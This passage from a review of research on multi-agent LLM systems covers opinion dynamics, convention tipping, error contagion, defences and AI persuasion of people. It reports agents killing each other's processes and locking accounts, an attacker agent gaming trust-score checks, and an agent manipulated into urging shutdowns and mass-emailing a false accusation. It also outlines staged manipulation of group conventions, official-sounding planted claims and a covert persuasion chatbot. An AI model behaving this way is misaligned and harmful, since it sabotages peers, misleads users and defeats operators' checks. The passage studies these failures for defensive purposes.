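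The two studies may conflict less than they seem to. Yazici and colleagues assigned the initial opinions, so an agent told to support Bitcoin could drift back to its model's own leaning. Abedini and colleagues let the honest agents give their own first answers, so a pull towards the initial opinion was almost the same as a pull towards the model's leaning, and the stubbornness term can capture both. Results also differ between language models. In *Opinion dynamics and mutual influence with LLM agents through dialog simulation*, from February 2026, five identical DeepSeek V3 agents followed the DeGroot model almost perfectly, while Mistral Large agents fitted neither of the two opinion models well.

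Neither equation can represent a model that leans towards an opinion no member started with. *Hidden Anchors in Multi-Agent LLM Deliberation* (2026) points out that both only average opinions, so no opinion can leave the group's initial range. To allow for this, *Characterizing Opinion Evolution of Networked LLMs* (2026) adds a constant bias to each update. If the supplier team's model leans towards the false claim by only 0.05 a round, the fully linked members settle at 0.85 instead of 0.69. Without any unyielding member, the same bias would take the whole team from 0 to 0.50. An analyst who skips the run without an attacker could easily attribute the model's own drift to the attacker.

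Dhayalkar (2026), in *Network Topology Does Not Matter*, goes further and argues that averaging is the wrong starting point. Eight small models each stated their confidence in a claim, read another agent's figure and answered again. Depending on the model, 22% to 68% of the new answers fell outside the range between its first answer and the other agent's. Some of this is drift that occurs even when the model sees no other agent's figure. But when the two figures were far apart, 5% to 24% of answers also moved away from the other agent's figure.

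Dhayalkar then simulated 10,000 agents that followed the measured response pattern. The network's connectivity explained almost none of the variation in the final average. Making 10% of the agents unyielding moved that average by at most 0.15. It mainly prevented consensus, which for one model fell from 91% of runs to 17%. In groups of 12 real agents, changing the network's topology moved the final confidence in false claims by at most 0.11, while changing the model moved it by up to 0.82.

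This seriously challenges anyone who hopes to predict a group's opinion from its map, but the paper's title overstates it. The models had at most 9 billion parameters and exchanged percentages in fixed wording, whereas Abedini and colleagues' attacker argued its case. Dhayalkar also mostly varied how densely the whole network was linked, which is a different question from where an attacker sits in it. It makes sense to measure the model's own leaning before measuring the effect of position.

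### Stronger models pull harder

Agents can differ in influence even when none is told to be stubborn. *Who Is the Influencer?* (Minegishi, Feng and colleagues, 2026) showed this with the naming game, in which pairs of agents meet repeatedly and the group gradually settles on a shared name for something. All the names are equally good, so an agent can't gain influence by proposing a better one.

Their groups had 24 agents, with eight each from a strong, a medium and a weak model of the same family. Each agent had a memory of the last 20 labels it had heard. Labels were meaningless strings such as "fmhja". Each model had its own label, and at the start its agents' memories contained only that one. In each step, one random agent said a label and another added it to its memory. The prompt did not mention agreement or any reward.

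In all seven families, including GPT-5, Claude 5 and Gemini, the group settled most often on the strongest model's label, then the medium model's, then the weakest's. With only two models in the group, it settled on the stronger one's label 81% of the time for Claude 5 (Opus 5 against Haiku 4.5) and 67% for GPT-5, compared with 50% expected by chance. When Minegishi and colleagues mixed three models of similar size from different families, the shares were 39%, 36% and 25%, too close to the one third expected by chance to tell whether any model had an advantage.

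They explain the result by *assertion strength*, which is how far a model favours the label that is most common in its memory. A model with a strength of 0 would say a label 60% of the time if it filled 60% of its memory. A model with a high strength would say it much more often, so it keeps repeating its own label while a few others trickle in. If *x_k* is label *k*'s share of what the group says and *w_k* is the strength of the model that brought it, the label spreads at the rate

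x_k × (w_k x_k − Σ w_l x_l²)

where the sum runs over all the labels. For the three Gemma 4 models, the estimated strengths were 3.44, 3.19 and 2.52. Starting from equal shares, the largest model's label initially gains about 4 percentage points in the time it takes to replace every memory once, and the smallest model's loses about 6. A small early lead then grows, because a label spreads faster the more agents already use it.

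The equation describes the results reasonably well, but it is not yet a forecasting tool. Its predicted changes for each round had a correlation of 0.65 with the real changes, and Minegishi and colleagues estimated the strengths from the same runs. They leave open whether anyone can measure assertion strength before the group meets. They also didn't test questions with a right answer, or groups in which some agents have more links than others.

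Many teams combine one strong model with several cheaper ones, and often make the strong model the coordinator. The other agents may adopt the coordinator's terms and formats both because of its role and because of the model it runs on. An operator could separate these two effects by swapping the coordinator's model with another agent's and replaying the same task.

### Critical mass

In the Friedkin–Johnsen model, each additional unyielding member shifts the group's opinions a bit further. Conventions often have a threshold instead. Suppose a group already agrees on a name and a few *committed* agents always use another. An ordinary agent that meets one of them fails to coordinate once, then meets several others who use the old name, and so keeps using it. With enough committed agents, its memory fills with failures and it switches. It then uses the new name with everyone it meets, and the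 old convention can collapse quickly. The critical mass is the smallest share of committed agents that causes this collapse.

In experiments with people, the critical mass was about 25%. In theoretical models it ranged from 10% to 40%, and in earlier work with AI agents from 2% to 67%, depending on the model. Every agent in that earlier AI work could meet every other, whereas Passaro and colleagues placed agents on networks. They could not run 10,000 live models, so they used tables, extracted earlier from four models, that give each model's probability of choosing either of two words based on its last five encounters. For each of 11 word pairs, they started the population in full agreement on one word and searched for the smallest share of agents committed to the other word that overturned the agreement in at least half of 200 runs.

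The medians mentioned earlier, 3% at the hubs and 35% at the nodes with the fewest links, come from their most unequal network, where the median for random placement was 16%. These look like very different numbers, but a rough calculation from the degrees in the study suggests that they reflect nearly the same amount of contact:

| Position of committed agents | Median share of agents | Approximate share of all link ends |
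|---|---|---|
| Hubs | 2.6% | 16% |
| Random | 16% | 16% |
| Fewest links | 35% | 17% |

Each link has two ends, so the last column is roughly the chance that an ordinary agent's next partner is a committed one. So few of the best-connected agents are enough because the top 2.5% have about 55 links each, compared with an average of 8.6. The medians combine several models and many word pairs, so the match may be partly luck. Still, it suggests that an operator assessing a group's exposure should measure the share of conversations that include suspect agents, as well as the number of such agents. On a network where links were spread more evenly, the medians were 6%, 13% and 15%.

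Individual cases also varied widely around the medians. In 27 cases the committed agents had to make up at least 95% of the population, and in seven of those the convention changed only when everyone was committed. With Llama 3.1, by contrast, two conventions collapsed without any committed agents, and for most of its less favoured words, between 1 and 32 agents in 10,000 were enough.

For most models other than Llama, randomly placed agents overturned a convention more easily on a sparse network than in a fully linked population. The reverse was true for Llama when its preferred word was the established one. The median share of agents needed was then 24% in the fully linked population and 31% on the sparsest network. A test in which everyone can meet everyone may therefore overstate or understate a group's resistance, depending on the model.

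These percentages should not be used directly in a risk assessment. Agents in the game chose between two words and remembered only five encounters, and the models (GPT-4o, Llama 3.1, QwQ and Phi-4) date from early 2025 or before. Many of the word pairs, such as "he" and "she", also come from a benchmark of stereotypes, so the models may have had unusually strong preferences. The advantage of hubs is more likely to apply in other settings, since the critical mass was never higher at the hubs than at random nodes.

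### Changing a convention in stages

A group may switch easily from its convention to one alternative but resist switching to another. *Indirect tipping* (Flint, Aiello and colleagues, 2026) calculated the critical mass for every pair among eight words for emotions, in large, fully linked populations of four models. In one DeepSeek population, 3% of the agents could move the group from one word to another, but moving it back took more than 63%. In another case, the group abandoned its word spontaneously, and no committed minority or majority could restore it.

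This makes indirect attacks possible. Suppose replacing convention A with B takes 40% of the agents, while replacing A with C takes 15% and C with B takes 20%. These numbers are invented, but Flint and colleagues found real cases with the same pattern. A group of 20% could promote C until everyone had adopted it, then switch to promoting B. It would succeed with half the agents a direct attack needs. If separate groups carried out the two stages, they would need 35% between them, which is still less than 40%. Some indirect routes reached conventions that no direct attack could establish.

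Fewer than 10% of the routes through one intermediate convention needed fewer agents in total than the direct route. Such shortcuts were more common when Flint and colleagues randomly shuffled the same thresholds among the pairs, so the conventions mostly form a consistent ranking. The same few conventions kept appearing as intermediates in the shortcuts, so a defender might have to watch only those.

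Attackers can sometimes succeed without completing the intermediate stage. In one Qwen population, changing the convention directly required 17% of the agents when a third word was also available. A group of 14% succeeded by briefly promoting the third word, which unsettled the old convention, and then switching to its real target. If the group switched too early, the old convention recovered, and if it switched too late, the third word took over. Fewer than one in five transitions had a window in which this worked.

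Operators who test only whether agents can change a convention directly could miss changes that happen in steps. Suppose a team of purchasing agents has settled on rejecting any supplier without a current certificate. Some agents arguing for ignoring certificates might fail to change the rule, but the same agents might succeed if they first argued for accepting a certificate that expired last month. With eight possible conventions, there are 56 direct changes to test, and the operator can work out the indirect routes from the results. However, the experiments used equally good options and one model at a time, so nobody yet knows how common indirect routes are when one convention is plainly better or the team combines different models.

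### Resisting manipulation without ignoring dissent

Making agents more stubborn is an obvious defence against a misleading member, but it weakens a correct member's influence just as much, because the Friedkin–Johnsen model does not account for whether an opinion is true. In the fully linked supplier team, raising everyone's stubbornness from 0.1 to 0.5 cuts the effect of an unyielding search agent from 0.69 to 0.20. If the supplier really has lost its certificate, the more stubborn team gives little weight to the only member that has read the right page.

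Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) describes an experiment in which an agent had to make 10 to 15 decisions, such as which route to take, using reports from four scouts. One scout lied at a fixed rate, and nobody told the agent that any source might be unreliable. The reports overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest scout's report. When this rate was set higher, the accuracy of the Sonnet models fell to 62%, while Mythos 5 stayed near 85%.

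In the other experiment, agents did badly if they trusted each other too little. Groups of four agents chose between two options, such as two candidates for a job. The facts known to all four favoured the worse option, while the decisive facts were spread among individual members. A single agent with all the facts nearly always chose correctly. Groups of Mythos 5 agents did so about 85% of the time, but groups of the other models did so only 17% to 36% of the time, which is worse than chance. Sometimes the agent with the key fact never mentioned it, or mentioned it and then gave way to the majority.

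Anthropic concludes that adjusting an agent's scepticism can't reduce both failures, because a more sceptical agent rejects more correct dissent and a less sceptical one accepts more lies. That is true of a fixed model, and adjusting its stubbornness involves the same trade-off. But Mythos 5 did best in both experiments, so the trade-off doesn't hold across models. An agent that is better at checking one claim against another can reject more lies and accept more correct dissent at the same time.

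Trusting some members more than others is another way out. Abedini and colleagues tried this by having the system's owner test each agent on ten warm-up questions with known answers. The owner then attached a trust score to everything the agent wrote, equal to the square of its accuracy, so an agent that got 80% right scored 0.64. The other agents had instructions to give more weight to high scores. This worked well until the attacker learned to answer the warm-up questions correctly. The table shows the share of honest agents that the attacker turned from a right answer to a wrong one:

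| Model | No trust scores | Warm-up scores | Warm-up scores, attacker cheats | Warm-up and random checks, attacker cheats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ministral-3-14B | 49% | 21% | 78% | 36% |
| Qwen3-235B | 22% | 3% | 61% | 8% |
| GPT-5 mini | 19% | 2% | 83% | 35% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 9% | 2% | 95% | 15% |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 10% | 5% | 46% | 17% |

In the last column, the owner also updated the scores on a random fifth of the real questions. Abedini and colleagues consider this an effective countermeasure, and it undoes most of the damage. But for three of the five models, the attacker still did better than it would have against a team with no trust scores. The attacker knew exactly which questions were the warm-up, which is a worst case. Even so, an operator who introduces trust scores should plan to keep checking them.

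Trust scores also require questions with known answers, and they rate agents rather than individual claims. A search agent with a mediocre record may be the only one that has read the supplier's latest notice, and its score would make the team more likely to overlook what it reports. If agents attach evidence to their claims, such as a saved copy of the notice, the others can check a claim regardless of who sent it.

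The remaining defence in the Friedkin–Johnsen model is to add more honest agents, which Abedini and colleagues found generally helped as teams grew from four to eight. It probably helps less when the agents are copies of one model and share its weaknesses. Anthropic gives several examples of such copies behaving alike. When 30 agents started building a game at the same time, 18 gave their branch of the code the same name, "mvp-game-loop". In another test, agents sharing a job queue all flooded it with requests, and in one run the system accepted 117 out of 2.4 million. In a pricing game, agents matched one another's prices to the penny even when they could not exchange messages. An analyst who saw only the outcome might wrongly conclude that one agent had led the others.

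Real agents can sabotage each other as well as argue. Anthropic told three agents to rewrite the same program, each in a different programming language, without telling them about one another. The agents killed each other's processes and locked each other's accounts, whereas an averaging model would predict a lasting disagreement. Almost all runs with Mythos 5 ended in a truce, but most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never settled.

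Operators can use the same replay to measure a team's resistance to false claims and its openness to true ones. One member insists on a false claim in half the runs and, just as firmly, on a true claim that only it can document in the other half. If the team accepts the false claim in 10% of runs and the true one in 80%, it is responding to the evidence. If the figures are 60% and 65%, it is mostly responding to insistence, and making the team more stubborn would lower both figures.

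## When an error spreads through a network

An error can spread even if nobody insists on it. A search agent may misread a web page and mention the mistake only once, but the mistake stays in the team's work if the analyst agent has already used it in a calculation. Opinion models describe this poorly because they average views, whereas a participant usually either relies on a claim or doesn't. Researchers instead borrow contagion models, which track how many participants have adopted the claim.

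### One exposure or several

In the *independent-cascade model*, each colleague who asserts a claim has a separate chance, β, of passing it on, so one exposure may be enough. If *k* colleagues assert the claim, the probability of adopting it is 1 − (1 − β)^*k*. If β is 0.2, this probability is 20% with one colleague, 36% with two and 59% with four.

In the *threshold model*, which the sociologist Mark Granovetter used in 1978 to explain how riots start, a participant adopts a claim only when enough others have done so. With a threshold of one half, someone who reads messages from four colleagues adopts a claim only once two of them assert it.

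Adding links can limit an error's spread in one model and increase it in another. Suppose one member of the five-member supplier team wrongly believes that the supplier has lost its safety certificate, and the others each have a threshold of one half. If everyone reads everyone, the claim spreads no further, because each member hears it from only one of four colleagues. In a star, it also stops if it starts with the search agent. But if it starts with the coordinator, the other four all adopt it in the next round, because they hear from nobody else. Extra links help here because members also hear from colleagues who don't believe the claim, whereas in the independent-cascade model extra links only add chances to adopt it.

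An operator can test which model fits an agent by showing it the same claim from one, two, three and then all four of its colleagues, and recording how often it relies on the claim. A gradual rise suggests an independent cascade, and a sudden jump suggests a threshold. Neither model distinguishes four colleagues who checked the certificate from four who copied the same web page, because both consider only the number of colleagues who made the claim.

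### When an error grows

Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, use the independent-cascade model to work out when a small error will grow. They track the probability *s_i*(*t*) that agent *i* relies on a particular false claim in round *t*:

s_i(t+1) = (1 − δ) s_i(t) + (1 − s_i(t)) × [1 − Π (1 − β s_j(t))]

The first term covers agents that already rely on the claim and keep it. The recovery rate δ is the probability that an agent drops it in any one round. The second term covers agents that pick the claim up. The product runs over every agent *j* that *i* reads and gives the probability that none of them passes the claim on.

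While the error is still rare, all these probabilities are small. Then 1 − *s_i* is close to 1, and an agent will hardly ever pick up the claim from two sources at once, so the square bracket is roughly β times the sum of the *s_j*. The equation simplifies to

s(t+1) ≈ [(1 − δ) I + βA] s(t)

where *A* is the matrix of edges, with a 1 for every link. Over many rounds, the error changes by a factor of 1 − δ + βρ per round, where ρ is the spectral radius of *A*. The error grows if this factor is above 1, which means

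βρ > δ

Suppose β is 0.2 and δ is 0.5. The star has a spectral radius of 2, so βρ is 0.4 and the error dies out, shrinking by about 10% a round in the long run. With everyone linked, the spectral radius is 4, so βρ is 0.8 and the error grows, at first by up to 30% a round. The full equation gives the average number of members who rely on the claim:

| Topology | Claim enters at | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Long run |
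|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star | Search agent | 1 | 0.70 | 0.57 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Star | Coordinator | 1 | 1.30 | 1.05 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Everyone linked | Any member | 1 | 1.30 | 1.38 | 1.42 | 1.57 |

An error at the star's coordinator does as much damage in round 1 as it would in the fully linked team, although it later fades. If the writer sends the memo after round 1, the later decline doesn't affect the memo. In the fully linked team, the number of members who hold the claim levels off because members keep dropping it and fewer are left to adopt it.

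These are averages, and chance matters a lot in a team of five. Even with everyone linked, the error has a 20% chance of disappearing in round 1, which happens if its source drops it and none of the other four picks it up (0.5 × 0.8⁴).

### Where the condition misleads

An error can reach the end of a one-way chain even though the chain has a spectral radius of 0, which under the growth condition means every error should die out. For a chain of five agents, Xie and colleagues estimated β at 0.92. At that rate, an error in the first agent crosses all four links 72% of the time (0.92⁴), even if each agent has only one chance to pass it on. The last agent often writes the final answer, so one surviving copy of the error can make that answer wrong. For a chain, an operator should multiply the passing probabilities along the path instead of using the growth condition.

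The estimated recovery rates cause another problem:

| Topology (five agents) | β | δ |
|---|---|---|
| Star | 0.67 | 0 |
| One-way chain | 0.92 | 0.005 |
| Chain with some return links | 0.85 | 0.02 |
| Everyone linked | 0.37 | 0.025 |

The agents hardly ever dropped an error once they had picked it up, so δ was close to zero. When δ is that low, almost any network with a loop meets the growth condition, so the condition no longer separates risky networks from safe ones. Xie and colleagues propose the ratio βρ/δ as a measure of risk, but it is about 59 for the fully linked team and infinite for the star. They acknowledge that the measure fails in such cases and describe it as a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor.

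These estimates also come from an easy test. The "error" was a random codeword, and an agent counted as having adopted it if its output contained the exact string. Agents have no reason to doubt or correct a codeword, so the low recovery rates are unsurprising. Each topology's curve had only four points from which to estimate two parameters, so the close fit is weak evidence for the model.

Xie and colleagues also fitted the model to logs of realistic attacks. Recovery rates were again 0.02 or lower, but the predicted share of affected agents was typically off by about 17 percentage points. The passing probability β ranged from 0.22 to 0.99 and differed by a factor of two between two star-shaped teams, so an operator has to measure it for each team.

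### Errors planted in six frameworks

For their main experiments, Xie and colleagues built teams of three or four agents in six popular frameworks. They put a plausible but outdated notice about a moved data source into one agent's instructions and tracked which agents relied on it. Every agent came to rely on it in five of the frameworks, as did 89% of agents in LangChain. Some teams included a reviewer or quality-assurance agent, but these agents did not reliably stop the spread.

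In the two star-shaped frameworks, how far an error spread depended heavily on where it entered. An error at the hub reached every agent, while an error at a worker affected only 16% of agents in CrewAI and 10% in LangGraph.

Wording mattered at least as much as position. In a separate experiment, Xie and colleagues put the false claim in an ordinary message and checked whether it affected the final output. A plainly stated claim rarely did, except in one MetaGPT setting, where it affected the output in 47% of runs. When they presented the claim as company policy or something similarly official, it affected the output in 85% to 100% of runs in five frameworks, and in 32% to 52% in CrewAI. The near-total spread in the first experiment therefore applies to errors that an agent receives in its own instructions, which it has little reason to question, and doesn't show that ordinary mistakes usually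 spread through a whole team.

The study also reports that errors become harder to correct over time, but the evidence is weak. Teams accumulated 1.0 "polluted rounds" when the correction came at step 2 and 3.9 when it came at step 6. This measure counts the faulty material that agents produced before the correction, so it would rise even if late corrections worked as well as early ones.

### When later agents correct the error

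Other experiments found that errors tend to shrink as work passes from agent to agent. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of two or three agents that wrote about topics such as photosynthesis and black holes. Each agent saw the original request and all the earlier answers. In the three-agent chains, a score for unsupported claims, on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.42 for the first agent to 0.27 for the last.

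They also followed individual claims from one agent to the next. The next agent corrected 35% of them, weakened 19%, kept 21% unchanged and made 7% worse. It dropped most of the rest from the text. It also lost some true statements, which helps explain why factual accuracy fell from 0.79 to 0.77.

Part of the improvement may come from the order of the models. GPT-5.3's average score is identical to the first position's, and Llama 3's is identical to the third's, so the main experiment evidently always used the same order. Llama 3 may simply make fewer unsupported claims. A comparison of different orders suggests that some of the effect is real, because GPT-5.3 scored about 0.42 when it came first in a three-agent chain and 0.33 when it came last. This difference is a little over half of the original drop. *Hallucination Cascade* also describes tests with deliberately inserted errors and longer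 chains, which would be more comparable with the framework experiments, but reports no results for them.

The growth model can't represent a reader that does better because it notices a colleague's mistake. In that model, a wrong source can only make its readers more likely to be wrong. Ganguly, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2026), in *Estimation of Propagated Risk in LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, allow the effect to go either way:

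log-odds that the receiver is wrong = evidence from its own output + Σ effect of each sender

The log-odds of a probability *p* are ln(*p*/(1 − *p*)). Each message has two possible effects, one if the sender is right and one if it is wrong, and the method weights them by how likely the sender is to be wrong. Suppose the writer's own output suggests a 20% risk of error, and the analyst agent is known to be wrong. An effect of +1.4 would raise the writer's risk to 50%, which might be appropriate if the memo repeats the analyst agent's figure. If the memo disputes the figure, an effect of −0.8 would lower the risk to 10%.

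A trained model estimates these effects from the text of the exchange, so the method works only after the receiver has replied. In teams of four small Qwen3 agents, it ranked a wrong answer as riskier than a right one about 5 percentage points more often, on average, than an established baseline did. With the smallest model on medical questions, it did little better than guessing.

Whether other agents can correct an error depends largely on whether they have received it too. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, Yu, Lu and colleagues (2026) tested six kinds of team with three Qwen models, on questions that require facts from several Wikipedia passages. Giving false information to one agent reduced the accuracy of the final answers by about 2 to 4 percentage points on average. Accuracy fell by 16 to 27 points when every agent that read the shared task received the false information.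 In one densely linked team, it fell from 38% to 8%.

This helps explain why the studies disagree. In *From Local Errors to System Failures*, the agents that didn't receive the false information could still check claims against the original task. In *Hallucination Cascade*, the topics were general knowledge, which later models had probably learned in training. But in the framework experiments, an agent that read the outdated notice had little to compare it with. An analyst assessing a team should therefore ask who could check a claim without relying on a colleague. In the supplier team, if only the search agent can open the supplier's page, nobody else can catch its mistake about the certificate.

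Yu and colleagues also tried to predict the damage without running the whole team many times. They measured how much each agent's output changes when its input contains an error, then combined these responses along the team's workflow. The predictions put the test conditions in nearly the right order, with an average rank correlation of 0.84, compared with 0.47 for a model that related the original error directly to the final answer. They were only slightly better than that model at predicting the size of the change, with an average error of 0.23 compared with 0.25. The method is therefore more useful for deciding which agent to help than for predicting how much damage an error will do. When the researchers gave retrieved evidence to the one agent that the method selected, accuracy rose by an average of 19 percentage points over a team without retrieval, and the team used 16% more tokens.

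### Checking claims on the way

The defence in *From Spark to Fire* also works by supplying evidence. It sits between the agents, splits each message into single claims, and compares them with a record of the claims it has confirmed. Claims that follow from the record go through. If a claim contradicts the record, the defence returns the message to its sender with the conflicting evidence and asks for a rewrite. Depending on the mode, it either checks uncertain claims or forwards them with a warning. The record also shows where each claim came from, so Xie and colleagues call it a lineage graph.

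They tested the layer on three of the six frameworks. Averaged over all attacks, its three modes kept the false claim out of the final output in 89%, 93% and 94% of runs. Having each agent review its own message before sending it did so in only 32%. In the weakest setting, however, the fastest mode succeeded in only 58% of runs. The modes used between 21,000 and 58,000 tokens per usable result, compared with 13,000 for self-review.

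Blocking false claims was essential. A version that only detected them kept the output clean in 3% of runs, about the same as no defence. Two rival methods kept it clean in more than three quarters of runs, but mostly by disrupting the work, since fewer than one in six of their runs produced something usable.

These results probably overstate what the layer would achieve in practice, because it could check uncertain claims against a knowledge base the researchers had built. Few firms have a comparable source on their suppliers' certificates. If the layer confirmed a false claim, it would also let through every later repetition of it.

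The layer slowed the spread but didn't reverse it. In LangGraph, the fastest mode cut the estimated β from 0.42 to 0.07, but the estimated δ was zero, so the growth condition still held. But the share of agents relying on the claim at the end fell from 80% to 18%, so slow growth may do little harm if the task finishes before the error spreads far.

### The conflict between reliability and containment

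Removing links takes fewer resources to contain errors, but it also leaves fewer agents or people able to catch a mistake. Niu, Shu and Zhao (2026) prove in *Reliability-Contagion Feasibility in LLM Multi-Agent Networks* that under some conditions no network can be both reliable enough and safe from spreading errors.

The supplier team illustrates the conflict. Suppose each member is right 80% of the time, independently of the others, and adopts the majority view among its own answer and those it reads. A majority of three is right 89.6% of the time and a majority of five 94.2%. Four answers are no better than three, because of ties. For every member to be right at least 90% of the time, each must therefore read all the others. But in the fully linked team, with β at 0.2 and δ at 0.5, errors grow. A ring, in which each member reads two neighbours, would contain the error, but each member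 would be right only 89.6% of the time. Meeting both goals requires changing the agents or how they check claims, so that β falls below 0.125 or δ rises above 0.8.

In Niu and colleagues' example, 32 agents are each right 65% of the time and need to reach 90% accuracy, which takes at least 16 links per agent. If one exposure in six leads an agent to adopt an error, every network is safe. If one in three does, networks in which all agents have the same number of links can be both accurate enough and safe with 16 to 24 links each. If two in three do, no network can be both.

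The weakest assumption is that agents make independent mistakes. Copies of one model often make the same mistakes, so linking an agent to more colleagues adds less reliability than the formula implies, but each extra link can still spread an error. The conflict may therefore be worse than the calculation suggests, and for some teams no number of links would reach the target.

The result also depends on whether a sender's links weaken as it gains readers. If they keep the same strength, adding links makes growth more likely. But if each sender divides a fixed amount of communication among its readers, each extra link weakens the others, and the growth factor is the same for every network. An agent that posts in a shared channel fits the first case because everyone receives the full message. An agent that writes to each colleague separately, with a limit on how much it can write in total, is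 closer to the second.

Niu and colleagues tested six copies of grok-4.3, one of which asserted a false answer. That copy misled an average of 0.67 neighbours when each agent had two links, 1.33 with four links and 1.67 with five. These results follow almost entirely from the test's design. The prompt gave each agent a reliability score for every source, and the agents always chose the source with the highest score, so a third of those exposed adopted the error regardless of the number of links. The test confirms that more links create more exposures, but it doesn't show how agents judge a claim without a reliability score.

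### Comparison with bank failures

Economists have studied a similar trade-off among banks that owe one another money. In *Systemic Risk and Stability in Financial Networks* (2015), Acemoglu, Ozdaglar and Tahbaz-Salehi showed that dense links make a banking system more stable when losses are small, but spread the damage when losses are large.

Suppose five banks can each absorb a loss of 3, and one of them fails with debts of 8. If it owes 2 to each of the others, they all survive. If the banks instead form a ring, in which each owes only the next, the first creditor loses 8 and fails, passing on a loss of 5. The second also fails and passes on 2, which the third can absorb. If the debts are 16 instead of 8, the densely linked banks lose 4 each and all fail. The banks in the ring all fail too, but separate groups with few links between them would confine the damage.

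Agents that follow a threshold behave somewhat like this. In the fully linked supplier team with a threshold of one half, the others ignore one wrong member, but two are enough to convert everyone.

The comparison with financial networks fails for agents that may adopt a claim after one exposure. Creditors share a bank's loss, so each loses less when there are more of them, but every reader of a false claim receives the whole claim. Agents can also refute an error and send the correction along the same links, whereas creditors can't erase a loss by checking it. The finance result is therefore a poor reason to link agents more densely, unless tests show that they adopt claims only when several colleagues agree.

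### Agents with real tools

*Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, 2026) describes a live trial in which both errors and corrections spread. The agents were built on Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, and had email accounts, chat, long-term memory and the ability to run commands on their own machines. Twenty researchers spent two weeks trying to make them misbehave. The results are individual cases, so they show what can happen but not how often.

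In one case, a researcher persuaded an agent called Ash to help write a "constitution" for the chat server and to keep a link to it in memory. The researcher could still edit the document, and later added invented holidays with instructions for each. Ash followed them and tried to get other agents to shut down. It also sent the link to another agent without being asked. To recover, Ash would have had to drop the link itself, because the researcher could always add another false instruction after Ash dropped one.

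In another case, a researcher posed as Ash's owner, accused a made-up person of planning to harm people, and told Ash to warn everyone. Ash emailed its whole contact list, and within minutes several people were asking about the message. The claim had spread from one agent directly to people, without passing through other agents. Malicious instructions that include a command for every reader to pass them on could spread through the same channels, although one agent recognised such a message and refused to post it.

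Even two agents can sustain a long exchange. When a researcher asked Ash and an agent called Flux to respond to each other's messages, they continued for at least nine days and used about 60,000 tokens. Flux also set up a background task to check for new messages indefinitely.

The same kind of contact also helped agents correct each other. A researcher asked two agents, Doug and Mira, to move a file. Doug refused and Mira complied. When both later posted summaries of their work in a shared channel, Doug warned Mira that the researcher was trying the same trick on both of them, and Mira agreed to stop. Removing the channel to keep errors from spreading would also have prevented this warning.

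Doug and Mira were less careful when they received an email claiming that someone had stolen their owner's chat account. Both correctly rejected the claim, but they checked it by asking that same account. Shapira and colleagues note that each then treated the other's agreement as support. If someone really had stolen the account, the thief could have reassured them both.

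## Measuring influence between AI systems and people

The people who asked about Ash's false warning had clearly read it, but that doesn't show whether they believed it. Replay can't show this either, because people also read newspapers, talk to colleagues and use other chatbots, and agent logs don't record any of that. Evidence about influence on people therefore comes mostly from randomised trials and from changes across whole populations.

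AI systems also differ from people in scale. A colleague influences a few people, whereas one model may talk to millions on the same day. On a map of influence, that model is a neighbour of each user and a common source for all of them, so two users can come to agree without influencing each other.

### What one conversation does

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four trials with 6,923 people and almost 19,000 text conversations. In three of the trials, people rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100. They were then randomly assigned to chat with an AI system, a human persuader or, as a control, a chatbot that discussed something non-political. They were not told whether their partner was human. After the conversation, which typically lasted about 14 minutes, they rated their agreement again.

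The human persuaders had strong incentives. The best debaters could win £1,000. They chose the issues themselves and spent about eight paid hours preparing. Some later returned after coaching that showed them what the AI would have written in their place.

| Persuader | Average shift compared with the control, in points |
|---|---|
| AI | 12.9 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
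| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament for laypeople | 7.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Random laypeople | 4.7 |

The AI's advantage seems to come from volume. It wrote 294 words per reply almost instantly, while the debaters wrote 54 in about a minute and a half. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human length and speed, it did no better than the coached debaters. The limit also cut its checkable claims from about 37 per conversation to 12. Across all the conditions, the number of claims predicted the shift better than the number of accurate claims did. An edge's weight therefore depends on the channel, and the same model would probably have less influence through short messages.

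An analyst can turn a shift into a weight by dividing it by the distance between the person's starting view and the view they heard. If someone starts at 40, hears the AI argue for 100, and moves to 53, they have moved 13 of the 60 points, which gives the AI a weight of 0.22. A canvasser's weight would be about 0.12.

Most of the effect had faded when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted people again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 to 0.4, too little to distinguish from zero. In the example, the AI's weight would drop from 0.22 to 0.03. This fading resembles the pull towards the initial opinion in the Friedkin–Johnsen model, although people did not return all the way.

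The fading also slows over time. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025), about 40% of the effect remained after a month. In the newer trials, about 15% remained after ten months, when almost nothing would have been left if effects had kept shrinking at the first month's rate. The comparison is rough because the studies used different models. An analyst should always state how long after the exposure a weight applies.

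A weight for opinions may also be a poor guide to behaviour. In the fourth trial, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI raised the average donation by 21 pence, while talking to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years raised it by 7 pence. But about four and a half months later, neither had a detectable effect on a new donation. Hackenburg and colleagues also cite their earlier work, *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026), as evidence that effects on attitudes and on behaviour can be uncorrelated.

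Believing a claim is different from passing it on. In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) had 3,996 Americans discuss a conspiracy theory they were unsure about with a model that argued for or against it. The model could substantially raise or lower belief. But when participants then wrote mock social media posts, the arguments against the theory had a large effect on the posts, while the arguments for it had little. An analyst who assumes that everyone who believes a claim will repeat it could therefore overestimate how far it spreads.

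### When the topic rarely comes up

These trials measure what happens once a persuasive conversation begins. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) tested persuasion during everyday chatbot use. They randomly divided 3,160 people into three groups. One group's chatbot covertly argued against the user's view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up. Another group used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation. The control group used only the ordinary chatbot.

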